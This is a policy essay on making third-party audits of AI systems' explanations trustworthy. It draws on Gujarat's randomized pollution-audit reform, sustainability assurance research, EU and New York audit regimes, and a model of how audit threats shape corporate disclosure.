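The scheme had several of the safeguards people now propose for AI audits. Every team of four needed degrees in specified subjects and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while honest sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

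For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant's | Random |
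| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees from a central pool |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

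Near the end of that year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants within the limit and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. If the plants had been aiming just below the limit, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster, so the auditors must have invented the cluster.

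The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits, and about 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few very high readings at plants outside the reform account for part of the difference between the two groups. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

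The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no rechecks can keep the money without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when rechecks are in place. Assigning auditors to plants at random would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part therefore could not expect an 80% fall.

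Gujarat kept most of the package. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that in January 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random, setting their fee in advance and having academic auditors recheck their work. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so officials have no say in the choice either. The experiment lasted only two years, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could shrink if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

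### Rechecking a judgement

Pollution readings suit this kind of checking because two competent people who sample the same outlet a few days apart should get similar numbers. Some claims about an AI system are even easier to recheck. The lender's decision records don't change from week to week, so a second verifier should find exactly the same 13-point approval gap.

Two honest verifiers may disagree about whether the lender's rule list gives a fair picture of the system. If their pay depended on agreeing with whoever rechecked their work, they would have a reason to guess that person's opinion. So accuracy pay makes sense only for counts and reruns. For judgements, the second verifier could check whether the first looked at the right evidence, such as the developer's records of the 20 rule lists it tried. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion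 from the same evidence. If they seldom do, the criteria may be too vague.

AI audits are also fewer and larger than pollution readings, which weakens the threat of a recheck. If each reading in Gujarat had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance that at least one of them would come up. A verifier who signs one dishonest report on an AI system would have an 80% chance of escaping. The threat deters a verifier who cares only about money if:

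*chance of a recheck × penalty > gain from the false report*

If a lenient report is worth $100,000 in future fees and the chance of a recheck is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to deter it, even if a recheck always exposes a false report. If the regulator rechecked half of all reports instead, a penalty of just over $200,000 would be enough.

### Who appoints and who pays

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer hire its own verifier, as companies hire their own financial auditors. The business that profits from the system pays, so no public body has to raise the money. The developer can also pick a firm that already understands its kind of software. A large audit firm has reason to protect its reputation, because one scandal could cost it more than any single client pays. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, and they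 found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. Lam and colleagues, who work for or with an AI audit company, consider an auditor independent even when the client pays, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

But Gujarat's original safeguards looked rigorous too. Duflo and colleagues add that recent US history shows even very concentrated markets need outside oversight. They cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

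AI developers can also influence their verifiers by controlling access to their systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants to examine a developer's next model may avoid findings that would annoy the developer. Even a charity that takes no money from the developer has this incentive.

Who chooses the verifier and sets the fee matters more than who pays. In Gujarat's permanent scheme, the plants still pay for their audits, but they cannot pick the auditor or negotiate the price. A law on AI explanations could do the same, with developers paying on a fixed scale and a regulator drawing verifiers at random from a qualified list. Random selection requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms can examine a certain kind of AI system and two of them have advised its developer, the regulator has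 only one independent firm left to appoint.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, all of which would have their own interests in the lender's case.

| Who pays | Why they might want an accurate report | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Buyers may not believe a soft one | It gains most from a kind one |
| Insurer | It has to price the risk of claims | It may ignore unfairness that leads to no claims |
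| Business customers | They have to rely on the system | A lender may also want its system to look fair |
| Regulator's fund or industry levy | A favourable report earns the fund nothing | Industry may press for low fees and quiet findings |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they recommend no model because there is little evidence about any of them. Insurers seem better suited to cyberattacks and accidents than to biased lending. A US insurer may have little reason to worry about a 13-point approval gap now that the CFPB has removed provisions that supported liability for unintended disparities. A regulator's fund looks like the better choice for the lender's explanation, because refused applicants are the readers least able to pay for a check.

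Appointing the verifier independently achieves little if the developer still decides what the verifier examines. Even a randomly chosen verifier would have checked only the three figures that Taylor Wimpey submitted. In Gujarat, by contrast, the rules fixed which pollutants the auditor had to measure.

### Rotation, other services and personal ties

Some regulators limit how long an auditor can keep a client, to stop the two from growing too close. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation when Congress was reforming company audits in 2002, but the final law left it out. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, probably because an auditor who had to leave one plant still had to please the next plant that hired them.

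Rotation is also expensive when the system takes a long time to learn. Suppose a verifier spends $60,000 learning the lender's system and $40,000 a year testing it. Hiring a new verifier every year costs $100,000 a year, while keeping one for three years costs an average of $60,000 a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits. A fixed term that the developer cannot end early or renew would protect a verifier who reports unfavorable findings.

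A firm that helped the developer choose its rule list would later be judging its own advice, and it might earn more from the advice than from the audit. Bans on selling other services address both problems. US law already restricts what auditors can sell to the public companies whose accounts they audit. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national environmental audit rules. They bar auditors from projects where they have previously consulted or have family or financial ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

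Rules this strict would exclude many of the experts on the most advanced AI, because they own shares in the leading companies or recently worked for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

Dependence on one client can threaten a verifier's independence as much as a shareholding. In other fields, regulators start to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay within 10%, a firm needs at least ten clients, which is difficult if it audits only the few companies at the forefront of AI. A firm that verifies credit systems has many lenders to choose from and could reasonably be held to that limit.

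### Liability for false assurance

Lam and colleagues include legal liability for false assurance among the possible safeguards. A bank that bought the lender's system because of a careless report might be able to prove a large loss. A refused applicant has a much weaker case, since the loss is small and the applicant may never have read the report. A duty that only the report's readers could enforce would therefore mostly protect businesses.

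A developer whose share price falls after a critical report may also sue the verifier, even if the report is right. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors usually have far less money than developers, so fear of a ruinous claim could make them refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most useful. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

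A cap on damages for honest mistakes, with no cap for fraud, might keep small firms in the market. The cap would have to stay well above what a verifier can earn by being lenient, or paying damages would become an ordinary business expense. Liability also works better for some claims than for others, because a court can establish that a verifier never recounted the approvals but would struggle to decide whether a fair-minded verifier should have objected to the rule list. Verifiers who feared lawsuits over such judgments would probably write longer disclaimers.

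### Accreditation and inspection

Accreditation shows that a verifier was competent when it was assessed. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in specialist subjects. This would help buyers, who can hardly judge a verifier's technical skill. But Gujarat's auditors had certificates while inventing readings, so someone also has to inspect verifiers' work.

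In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, oversees financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. Government would approve its standards, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation and have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. To stop the industry or one government from capturing it, many of its board members would come from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove them.

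India's 2025 rules let officials overrule environmental auditors. Auditors are assigned to projects at random, but if an official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's prevails, with written reasons and approval from a senior civil servant. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the audit merely advisory and that nothing requires the audit to be published. It suggests that officials check a random sample of audits instead. For AI explanations, checking a sample seems a better use of officials' time, because few of them could outdo a specialist on technical questions.

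Lam and colleagues warn that an auditor who designs and runs the tests may lack the distance to criticise them, so they prefer to have the company run the tests and the auditor examine the evidence. They accept that this is more open to rubber-stamping. That risk is serious with AI explanations, because a developer who runs the tests can also choose which system and cases are tested. It would be safer for the verifier to run the important tests and for an inspector to review them.

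Audits shift the public's trust from companies to auditors, who then need auditing themselves, and so on. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called this the "regress of mistrust". Publishing the results of random rechecks would at least let outsiders see how often the verifiers are wrong.

### Accountants, laboratories and joint teams

Few firms have all the skills needed to verify the lender's explanation. Accountants know how to test whether records are complete, and they have long-standing rules on independence. They would probably ask whether any applications were missing and find the ones that the fraud filter rejected. But they might accept the claim that postcode has little effect after testing postcode alone. A technical laboratory would be more likely to test postcode together with length of residence, but it might use whatever file the developer sent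 without checking that the file was complete.

ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* makes the same point about people, noting that one person seldom has the necessary mix of technical, auditing, legal, ethical and industry skills. The 2025 standard is for firms that certify how companies manage their AI. Such a certificate shows that a developer has suitable procedures, but the developer's explanations could still be misleading.

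Brundage and colleagues expect audit teams from several organisations to be common for some years, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole result. Without a lead auditor, the accountants and the laboratory could each assume that the other had checked the data. An independent firm might also sign a report that a less independent subcontractor wrote. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring the lead auditor to sign personally improves the work.

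### The supply of AI auditors

Estimates of how many people could do this work vary widely. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred full-time staff specialise in evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, had between 21 and 50 employees. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 12,500 people working in AI assurance at 524 companies in the UK alone. The UK figure uses a much broader definition, and the roadmap says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

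Neither figure shows how many people could verify an explanation of a credit system. Many statisticians and data scientists could probably learn to do it. Universities are another source of verifiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, and engineering colleges did the rechecks in Gujarat.

Audit costs are just as uncertain. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit of an advanced AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels, and $1 million or more at the next. Auditing a lender's system should cost much less.

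Professional standards are at an early stage. Eight American and British organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its first standard, AEF-1, an evaluator's pay should not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. This is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator that complies may still want the developer to hire it again.

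The UK is trying to create a recognised AI assurance profession. Its government considered certifying individuals, certifying audit processes and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Process certificates could give the false impression that there are agreed methods, and in a comparable cybersecurity scheme each certificate took six months to a year. There were also few standards against which to accredit firms. Certificates of individual competence already existed, but none of the issuers was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

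The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to build the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it for an initial term of one year. The first-year tasks include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the information that different kinds of assurance require, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. People will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register.

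The list of required information may be the most useful of these for verifying explanations, because a verifier could cite it when a developer refuses to share its working records. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names the British Standards Institution among the founding members. The institution sells algorithm audits, so it has a commercial interest in what the profession requires, though UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, are also members. The code is supposed to cover independence, but none of the published first-year tasks deals with who appoints or pays the verifier. A registered professional could therefore still depend on the developer for next year's fee.

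## What assurance and compulsory audits have achieved

In Gujarat, researchers could tell how often auditors lied because engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again. People who study sustainability assurance rarely have a second measurement, so most of them count restatements, which are revisions of figures a company has already published.

### What a correction can show

The number of errors a company corrects depends on three things:

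*errors corrected = errors made × share found × share admitted*

Companies that publish the same number of corrections can have very different numbers of errors left. A careful company might make 5 errors, find 4 and admit all 4, while a careless one might make 40, find 8 and admit only 4. The careful company then has 1 uncorrected error and the careless one has 36. A good verifier raises the share of errors found, so more corrections may mean better checking. They may also mean that the verifier missed the errors the first time, which is how people usually read restatements of financial accounts. The count also leaves out errors that the verifier catches before publication, although catching these should be the main benefit of assurance.

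Po-Chang Chen, Brian Ballou and two colleagues treat corrections as a sign of improvement. Their study, summarised in Journal of Accountancy's *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (2019), covers 2,339 reports from 42 countries. Of these, 848 had assurance and 472 contained restatements. The odds of correcting an error were 1.87 times as high with assurance as without it. For example, if 2% of unassured reports corrected an error, about 3.7% of assured ones would. In one case, the Swiss company Givaudan corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and groundwater, and credited EY's assurance work with finding the mistakes.

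The study also found that accounting firms were better than other assurers at detecting errors and that their clients' errors were less likely to recur. The second result is more persuasive, because a company's carelessness could explain why more errors were found but would not easily explain why fewer followed. However, the study measured error by whether a report contained error corrections and no other restatements, and only about 57 reports did. Ballou and a co-author hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte, and the article advises accountants on using the results to win clients. These are reasons to look for confirmation elsewhere, though they don't make the figures wrong.

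Michelon, Patten and Romi (2019) argue in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices* that assurers may use corrections to sell their services, since each correction draws attention to a problem with the data and to someone who can fix it. They cite earlier interviews at one of the four largest accounting firms, whose staff deliberately showed clients how poor the clients' sustainability data were.

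They examined 1,200 reports by large US companies from 2010 to 2014. Restatements appeared in 99 of the 290 assured reports (34%) and in 78 of the 910 without assurance (9%). The table compares the odds of a restatement with and without assurance in the two studies, after allowing for other differences between companies.

| Kind of restatement | 42 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of an error | 1.87 times | 3.77 times |
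| Change of method, scope or definition | 2.35 times | 1.72 times |
| Change of less than 5% | Not reported | 2.80 times |

Some of the American restatements changed a figure by as little as 0.02%, and consultants' clients were more likely than accountants' clients to publish such small changes. In 25 of the 99 assured reports, the assurer had not checked the restated figure. Restatements did not visibly harm assurers. Companies that restated were more likely to keep the same assurer, and assurers whose clients restated were more likely to gain clients the next year. Share prices did not react to the restatements.

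The same pattern could arise if honest but pedantic verifiers corrected trivial errors and clients stayed because they were satisfied. Michelon and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate a sales tactic from the ordinary difficulties of a young field. Part of their case is that assurance was more strongly linked to error corrections than to changes of method, which they associate with learning. The 42-country study found the opposite. The sales-tactic explanation may therefore fit the US market of the time better than other markets. Consultants carried out 226 of the 290 US engagements, while accounting firms did most of the work in the international sample.

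### Who gains from a correction

The direction of corrections is more informative than their number. *Restatement of CSR Reports* (Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2020) studied the world's 250 largest companies from 2006 to 2013. More than a third of the reports contained restatements, and the median restated figure changed by almost 10%. About half the companies restated four or more times.

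Most of the original errors had flattered the company, mainly in social figures such as those on workplace hazards. Audited reports were more likely to contain corrections of flattering figures. This is some of the best evidence that verifiers work against greenwashing, because a company usually has little to gain by admitting that its record was worse than it had claimed. The researchers think most of the errors came from weak information systems, which improved over time, rather than an intention to mislead.

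But a company can gain from making last year look worse. Suppose it reported 100 injuries last year and has 105 this year. If it revises last year's figure to 110, a rise of 5% becomes a fall of about 5%. *CSR Restatements* (2023) found signs of this among Australian companies between 2004 and 2020. Companies that tied pay to social and environmental measures restated more often, and their restatements tended to make the current year look like an improvement. A verifier should therefore ask whether anyone's bonus depends on a restatement, even one that appears to correct an old error.

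AI developers could do the same with approval gaps. The lender's developer might recalculate last year's gap to include applicants rejected by the fraud filter, exclude such applicants from this year's gap, and announce progress. The verifier would need to check that both years use the same method.

### Accountants and other assurers

*Choice of Assurance Provider and Impact on Quality of Sustainability Reporting* (Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, 2024) compares accounting firms with other assurers, using data from 32 countries. Accounting firms' clients made more changes to their measures and corrected more past errors. Clients of both kinds of assurer followed the widely used reporting guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) more fully. The researchers conclude that other assurers concentrate on how much a company discloses, while accountants also attend to the quality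 of what it discloses. It made little difference whether the accounting firm also audited the company's financial accounts.

This supports the 42-country study's finding in favor of accountants, but both studies use corrections as a measure of quality, so both could be wrong in the same way. The American study found no difference between accountants and consultants in how often their clients corrected errors.

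The studies also differ on whether reporting guidelines are enough by themselves. In the Journal of Accountancy article, companies that used GRI's guidelines were no better at finding or preventing errors. Pinnuck and colleagues found that companies using them were less likely to have overstated their performance. These findings could both be true if guidelines limit the choice of flattering methods but don't prevent data errors, such as a mistyped meter reading. That would be a reason to want both published criteria for AI explanations and someone to check the numbers.

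### Why better companies may choose assurance

In most of these studies, the companies decided for themselves whether to buy assurance. A company with a good record has more to gain from proving it and probably keeps better data, so its report might be better than a competitor's even if the verifier did nothing. But companies with poor records may also buy assurance to mask them when they come under public pressure, according to a theory cited in *Does better sustainability reporting assurance lead to better reporting?* (Mio, Scarpa and Trevisani, 2024).

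Michelon and colleagues tried to deal with this by pairing 186 assured reports with unassured reports from similar companies. Assured reports still contained more restatements. But pairing accounts only for differences researchers can observe, such as size and profit, and not for a conscientious sustainability manager who both keeps good records and persuades the board to pay for assurance. The Gujarat researchers avoided the problem by assigning plants at random, which none of these studies did.

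When a law makes assurance compulsory, companies no longer choose whether to get it, but researchers also lose the unassured companies they need for comparison. Mio and colleagues therefore asked whether better assurance went with better reports. They studied 111 large companies in Italy, France and Spain, the three EU countries that required assurance under the earlier reporting rules. They scored each verifier's statement on seven points, including the level of assurance and the standards used, and scored each company's report separately.

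Each extra point on the assurance score went with about 0.27 more points on the report score. Reports with the highest assurance score, 13, would therefore be expected to score 1.6 points more than those with the lowest, 7, which is about 30% of the average report score of 5.3. But differences in assurance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in report scores. A well-run company might also write a fuller report and hire a more thorough verifier without one causing the other.

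A bigger weakness is that the study's measure of report quality gave no points for accuracy. A report could earn one point for being readable, one for following a reporting standard and up to ten for covering the topics that the data company Bloomberg looks for. A company that invented every figure could therefore score very well. On a similar scale, the lender's rule list would get full marks for readability.

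One recent study came closer to measuring accuracy. *The CSRD*, by Kamp-Roelands, cites 2025 research by Braam and colleagues that found a smaller gap between what companies report and how they perform when they have reasonable assurance. This gives some support to paying for that higher level of assurance.

### The first reports under the EU directive

Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) covers 52 of the largest companies that reported in 2025 under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. All received an unqualified conclusion, meaning the verifier found no material problem to report. On average, the assurance cost an estimated 19% as much as the audit of the company's accounts, ranging from 2% to 76%.

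Kamp-Roelands compared the assurance reports of 75 Dutch listed companies before and after the new rules. The Netherlands had not yet turned the directive into law, but most of the companies followed it anyway.

| Assurance reports of the 75 companies | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with assurance | 45 | 63 |
| Assurance on a few chosen indicators only | 15 | 4 |
| Companies judged only against their own criteria | 16 | 3 |
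| At least some reasonable assurance | 8 | 4 |
| Qualified conclusions | 2 | 0 |
| Paragraphs emphasising a particular matter | 2 | 59 |

The biggest improvement was in scope. Fewer companies could submit only a handful of figures for checking, as Taylor Wimpey had done. Companies also used common criteria, which makes their reports easier to compare, but fewer paid for reasonable assurance.

The lack of qualified conclusions is surprising, since 18 more companies had assurance than the year before and many had new systems for collecting data. Kamp-Roelands suggests that auditors may have asked companies to describe the uncertainties in their reports, then drawn attention to those passages instead of qualifying their conclusions. This can be appropriate if the description is specific. However, almost all the paragraphs used standard wording about unreliable data or the subjective choice of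 topics, so readers learn very little from them about any one company.

Auditors also avoided judging whether the reports gave a fair picture. EU audit regulators had suggested a conclusion with the words "fairly presented", but none of the auditors used it. In 57 cases, they concluded only on whether the company had followed the rules. Kamp-Roelands thinks they may have feared lawsuits. In Unilever's annual report, KPMG warned that anyone else who relied on its assurance "will do so at its own risk". If auditors are this cautious about carbon emissions, they will probably resist judging whether the lender's rule list gives a fair picture of its system.

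Regulators were harder to satisfy. In 2025, national authorities examined 263 statements that companies had prepared under the new rules and took formal action in 60 cases, according to the EU's securities regulator (ESMA, 2026). In 55 of these, they only asked for a correction in a future statement. They made companies publish a corrective note in three and reissue the whole statement in two. They also made 34 informal recommendations about shortcomings that were not material.

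This implies that the 60 formal actions concerned material faults, and that some of the statements had probably received clean assurance conclusions. ESMA does not match the actions to the verifiers' reports, so the number is unknown. A verifier giving limited assurance may miss a material fault without having done poor work. Still, clean conclusions from nearly every verifier are weak evidence that nearly every report was right.

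Some verifiers outside the group of 52 did object. Accountancy Europe lists qualified opinions over missing Scope 3 emissions, missing figures on the materials companies use, and reliance on unverified third-party data.

Verifiers may also have done useful work that readers never saw. AFM's *CSRD assurance* (2026), a review of six audit firms by the Dutch financial regulator, describes assurance teams that got companies to complete their greenhouse gas figures and apply the reporting standards correctly. Studies of restatements miss this kind of benefit. However, the review does not count these cases, and it relies on the firms' own accounts for much of what it reports about their staff and expertise.

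So far, assurance under the directive has mainly tested whether companies followed the reporting rules, with some checking of figures. An equivalent duty for AI explanations would probably stop developers from choosing which claims to have checked, but it would be less likely to expose a misleading explanation that met every requirement.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer must have its hiring or promotion tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. For the lender's second group, the result would be 0.74.

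The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, although it may face claims under other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is hiding a bad result.

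Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths threshold. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Companies can therefore still disclose selectively under a legal duty to disclose if they decide whether the duty covers them.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city agency had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right agency. Misdirected calls matter because the agency relied on complaints, and a rejected candidate may not know that an employer used such a tool.

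These audits check whether an employer's figures are accurate, but they don't check any explanation. An auditor could correctly report the lender's ratio of 0.74 while the developer published a rule list that implied 0.88, and nobody would have to compare the two. Adding that comparison would take little extra work, since the auditor already has the outcomes.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

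The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors must give reasonable assurance, a higher level than the EU requires for sustainability reports. They judge each of the platform's duties separately and give an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, they must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to set out what it will do. The first round of reports came out in late 2024.

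The duty closest to AI explanations is to describe recommender systems in the terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. An auditor could check this at three depths. The lightest is to check the paperwork by confirming that the terms contain the required description. The next is to check the procedure by finding out whether engineers tell the people who write the terms when the system changes. To check whether the description is true, the auditor has to vary the criteria and see whether the recommendations change as described.

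The EU's rules for these audits provide for tests of algorithms, so auditors can go as far as the third check. But the act doesn't specify how closely the description must match the system. The platform also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the auditor adopts them without question, the platform has in effect set the criteria for its own audit. Readers therefore need to know which tests the auditor performed before relying on a positive conclusion about this duty.

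Even a thorough check of the terms might not cover the explanations that users notice. TikTok's false statement "You commented on similar videos" appeared beside individual recommendations. An auditor could reasonably find the general description of the system accurate without testing any of these messages. A law meant to protect refused applicants would have to explicitly include individual explanations in the audit.

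### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. They start in 2028, so there are no results yet.

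The auditors will examine whether developers comply with their safety duties. This mainly tests procedure, though an auditor may have to check facts to establish whether a developer did what it promised. A developer could pass even if its model gave loan applicants false reasons for their rejection, unless one of its safety commitments covered those reasons. The law would cover the lender's system only if a frontier developer had built its model, and even then the audit would examine that developer's compliance with its safety duties, not the lender's explanations.

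## How a legal duty would change what developers disclose

A law requiring assurance of AI explanations would improve the checking, but it would also make developers reconsider what they publish, and some might publish less. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of environmental reporting, the threat of an audit leads some companies to disclose more and others to disclose nothing.

### The choice between one fact, two facts and silence

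In the model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly. Suppose a good result adds $10 million to the company's market value and a bad one adds nothing. Investors know how likely good results are at such a company, but not what the results were. The company itself learns only some of the results. It can publish or withhold what it knows but cannot lie, because outsiders can verify anything it publishes.

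A campaigner investigates any company that publishes one good result and nothing about its other activity. If the company has hidden a bad result, the campaigner may find out and punish it, for example by organising a boycott. The campaigner does not punish companies that admit to bad results or publish nothing.

The difficult case is a company that knows one good result and one bad one. If it publishes both, investors value it at $10 million. If it publishes only the good one, investors may think it doesn't know the other. If the company has an excellent reputation, they will then value the unknown activity at almost $10 million too. Partial disclosure can therefore raise the company's value by at most $10 million. If it publishes neither, it gets no credit for the good result but doesn't risk punishment.

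The company's decision depends largely on this ratio:

*ratio = chance of detection × penalty ÷ largest possible gain*

Suppose the penalty is $40 million and the most any company can gain from partial disclosure is $10 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $4 million, or 0.4 times the maximum gain, so some companies still mislead. With a 25% chance, the expected penalty is $10 million, which equals the maximum gain, so partial disclosure stops.

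Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give these choices for a company that learns half of its results and finds itself with one good and one bad:

| Chance that each result is good | Choice at a ratio of 0.4 | Choice at a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Publish both | Publish both |
| 40% to 57% | Sometimes both, sometimes only the good one | Publish both |
| 57% to 67% | Publish only the good one | Publish both |
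| 67% to 75% | Publish only the good one | Publish neither |
| 75% to 88% | Sometimes only the good one, sometimes neither | Publish neither |
| Above 88% | Publish neither | Publish neither |

Companies with middling reputations are the most tempted to mislead. A company with a poor reputation has little reason to hide a bad result. If investors give it a 30% chance of success, they value an unknown activity at no more than $3 million, which is less than the expected penalty of $4 million. A company with a very good reputation gains little by announcing a success that investors already expected.

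### Why companies with good reputations fall silent

When the ratio rises from 0.4 to 1, a company with a 60% chance of good results starts publishing bad results as well as good ones, while a company with a 70% chance stops publishing either, so its readers learn less than before.

Once the penalty is high enough to stop partial disclosure, a company with a mixed record stays silent if its chance of good results exceeds:

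*1 ÷ (2 − share of its results that the company knows)*

For a company that knows half its results, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. Investors value such a company with an 80% chance of good results at $16 million before it reports anything. If its record is mixed, publishing it would reduce the company's value to $10 million. Saying nothing would reduce it only to about $12.7 million, because investors cannot tell whether the company has bad news or doesn't know its results.

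The more a company knows about its own results, the less it can use ignorance as an excuse for silence. A company that knows 10% of its results stays silent when its chance of success is above 53%, but one that knows 90% stays silent only when that chance is above 91%. When investors are sure that a company knows all its results, they treat silence as an admission of bad ones.

There is fairly good evidence for the first half of this prediction, that pressure makes companies with likely problems more open. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. They also cite research which found that shareholder resolutions prompted more disclosure from companies in polluting industries than from others. Their case for silence among companies with good records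 rests mainly on theory and on interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good deeds for fear of seeming self-serving.

### Duties to explain and to test

A law could require assurance only for explanations that developers choose to publish. The lender's developer might then withdraw its rule list to avoid the check, if it had a good reputation and had never calculated the approval gap. Refused applicants would still receive reasons, because US credit law requires them, but banks choosing between systems would lose the list's account of how the system decides, imperfect as it was.

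If the law requires explanations to be assured, it therefore also needs to require developers to provide them, so that staying silent is illegal. It needs to require internal testing too, because a developer that never measures its approval gap can plead ignorance of it. In the model, companies have no reason to keep better records, since these make it harder to claim they didn't know. Lyon and Maxwell cite research from 2000 which found that many US companies avoided an environmental management standard to limit outsiders' access to their internal information.

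In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2006, Lyon and Maxwell also considered compulsory disclosure. They concluded that it could work better than audits by campaigners, but that the necessary penalties might be too large to be politically acceptable. If a company gains $10 million by hiding a bad result and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter it. A verifier who raised that chance to 80% would bring the threshold down to $12.5 million. Assurance could therefore make a disclosure law workable with fines that a legislature might accept.

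CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) makes a different economic case for compulsory disclosure. It argues that consumers tend to believe the most agreeable story they can rationalise, so companies benefit when customers know little about their practices. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, investors become suspicious when a company says nothing. If buyers of AI systems are more like those consumers than like these investors, developers lose less by staying silent than the model suggests, and a duty to explain is more important.

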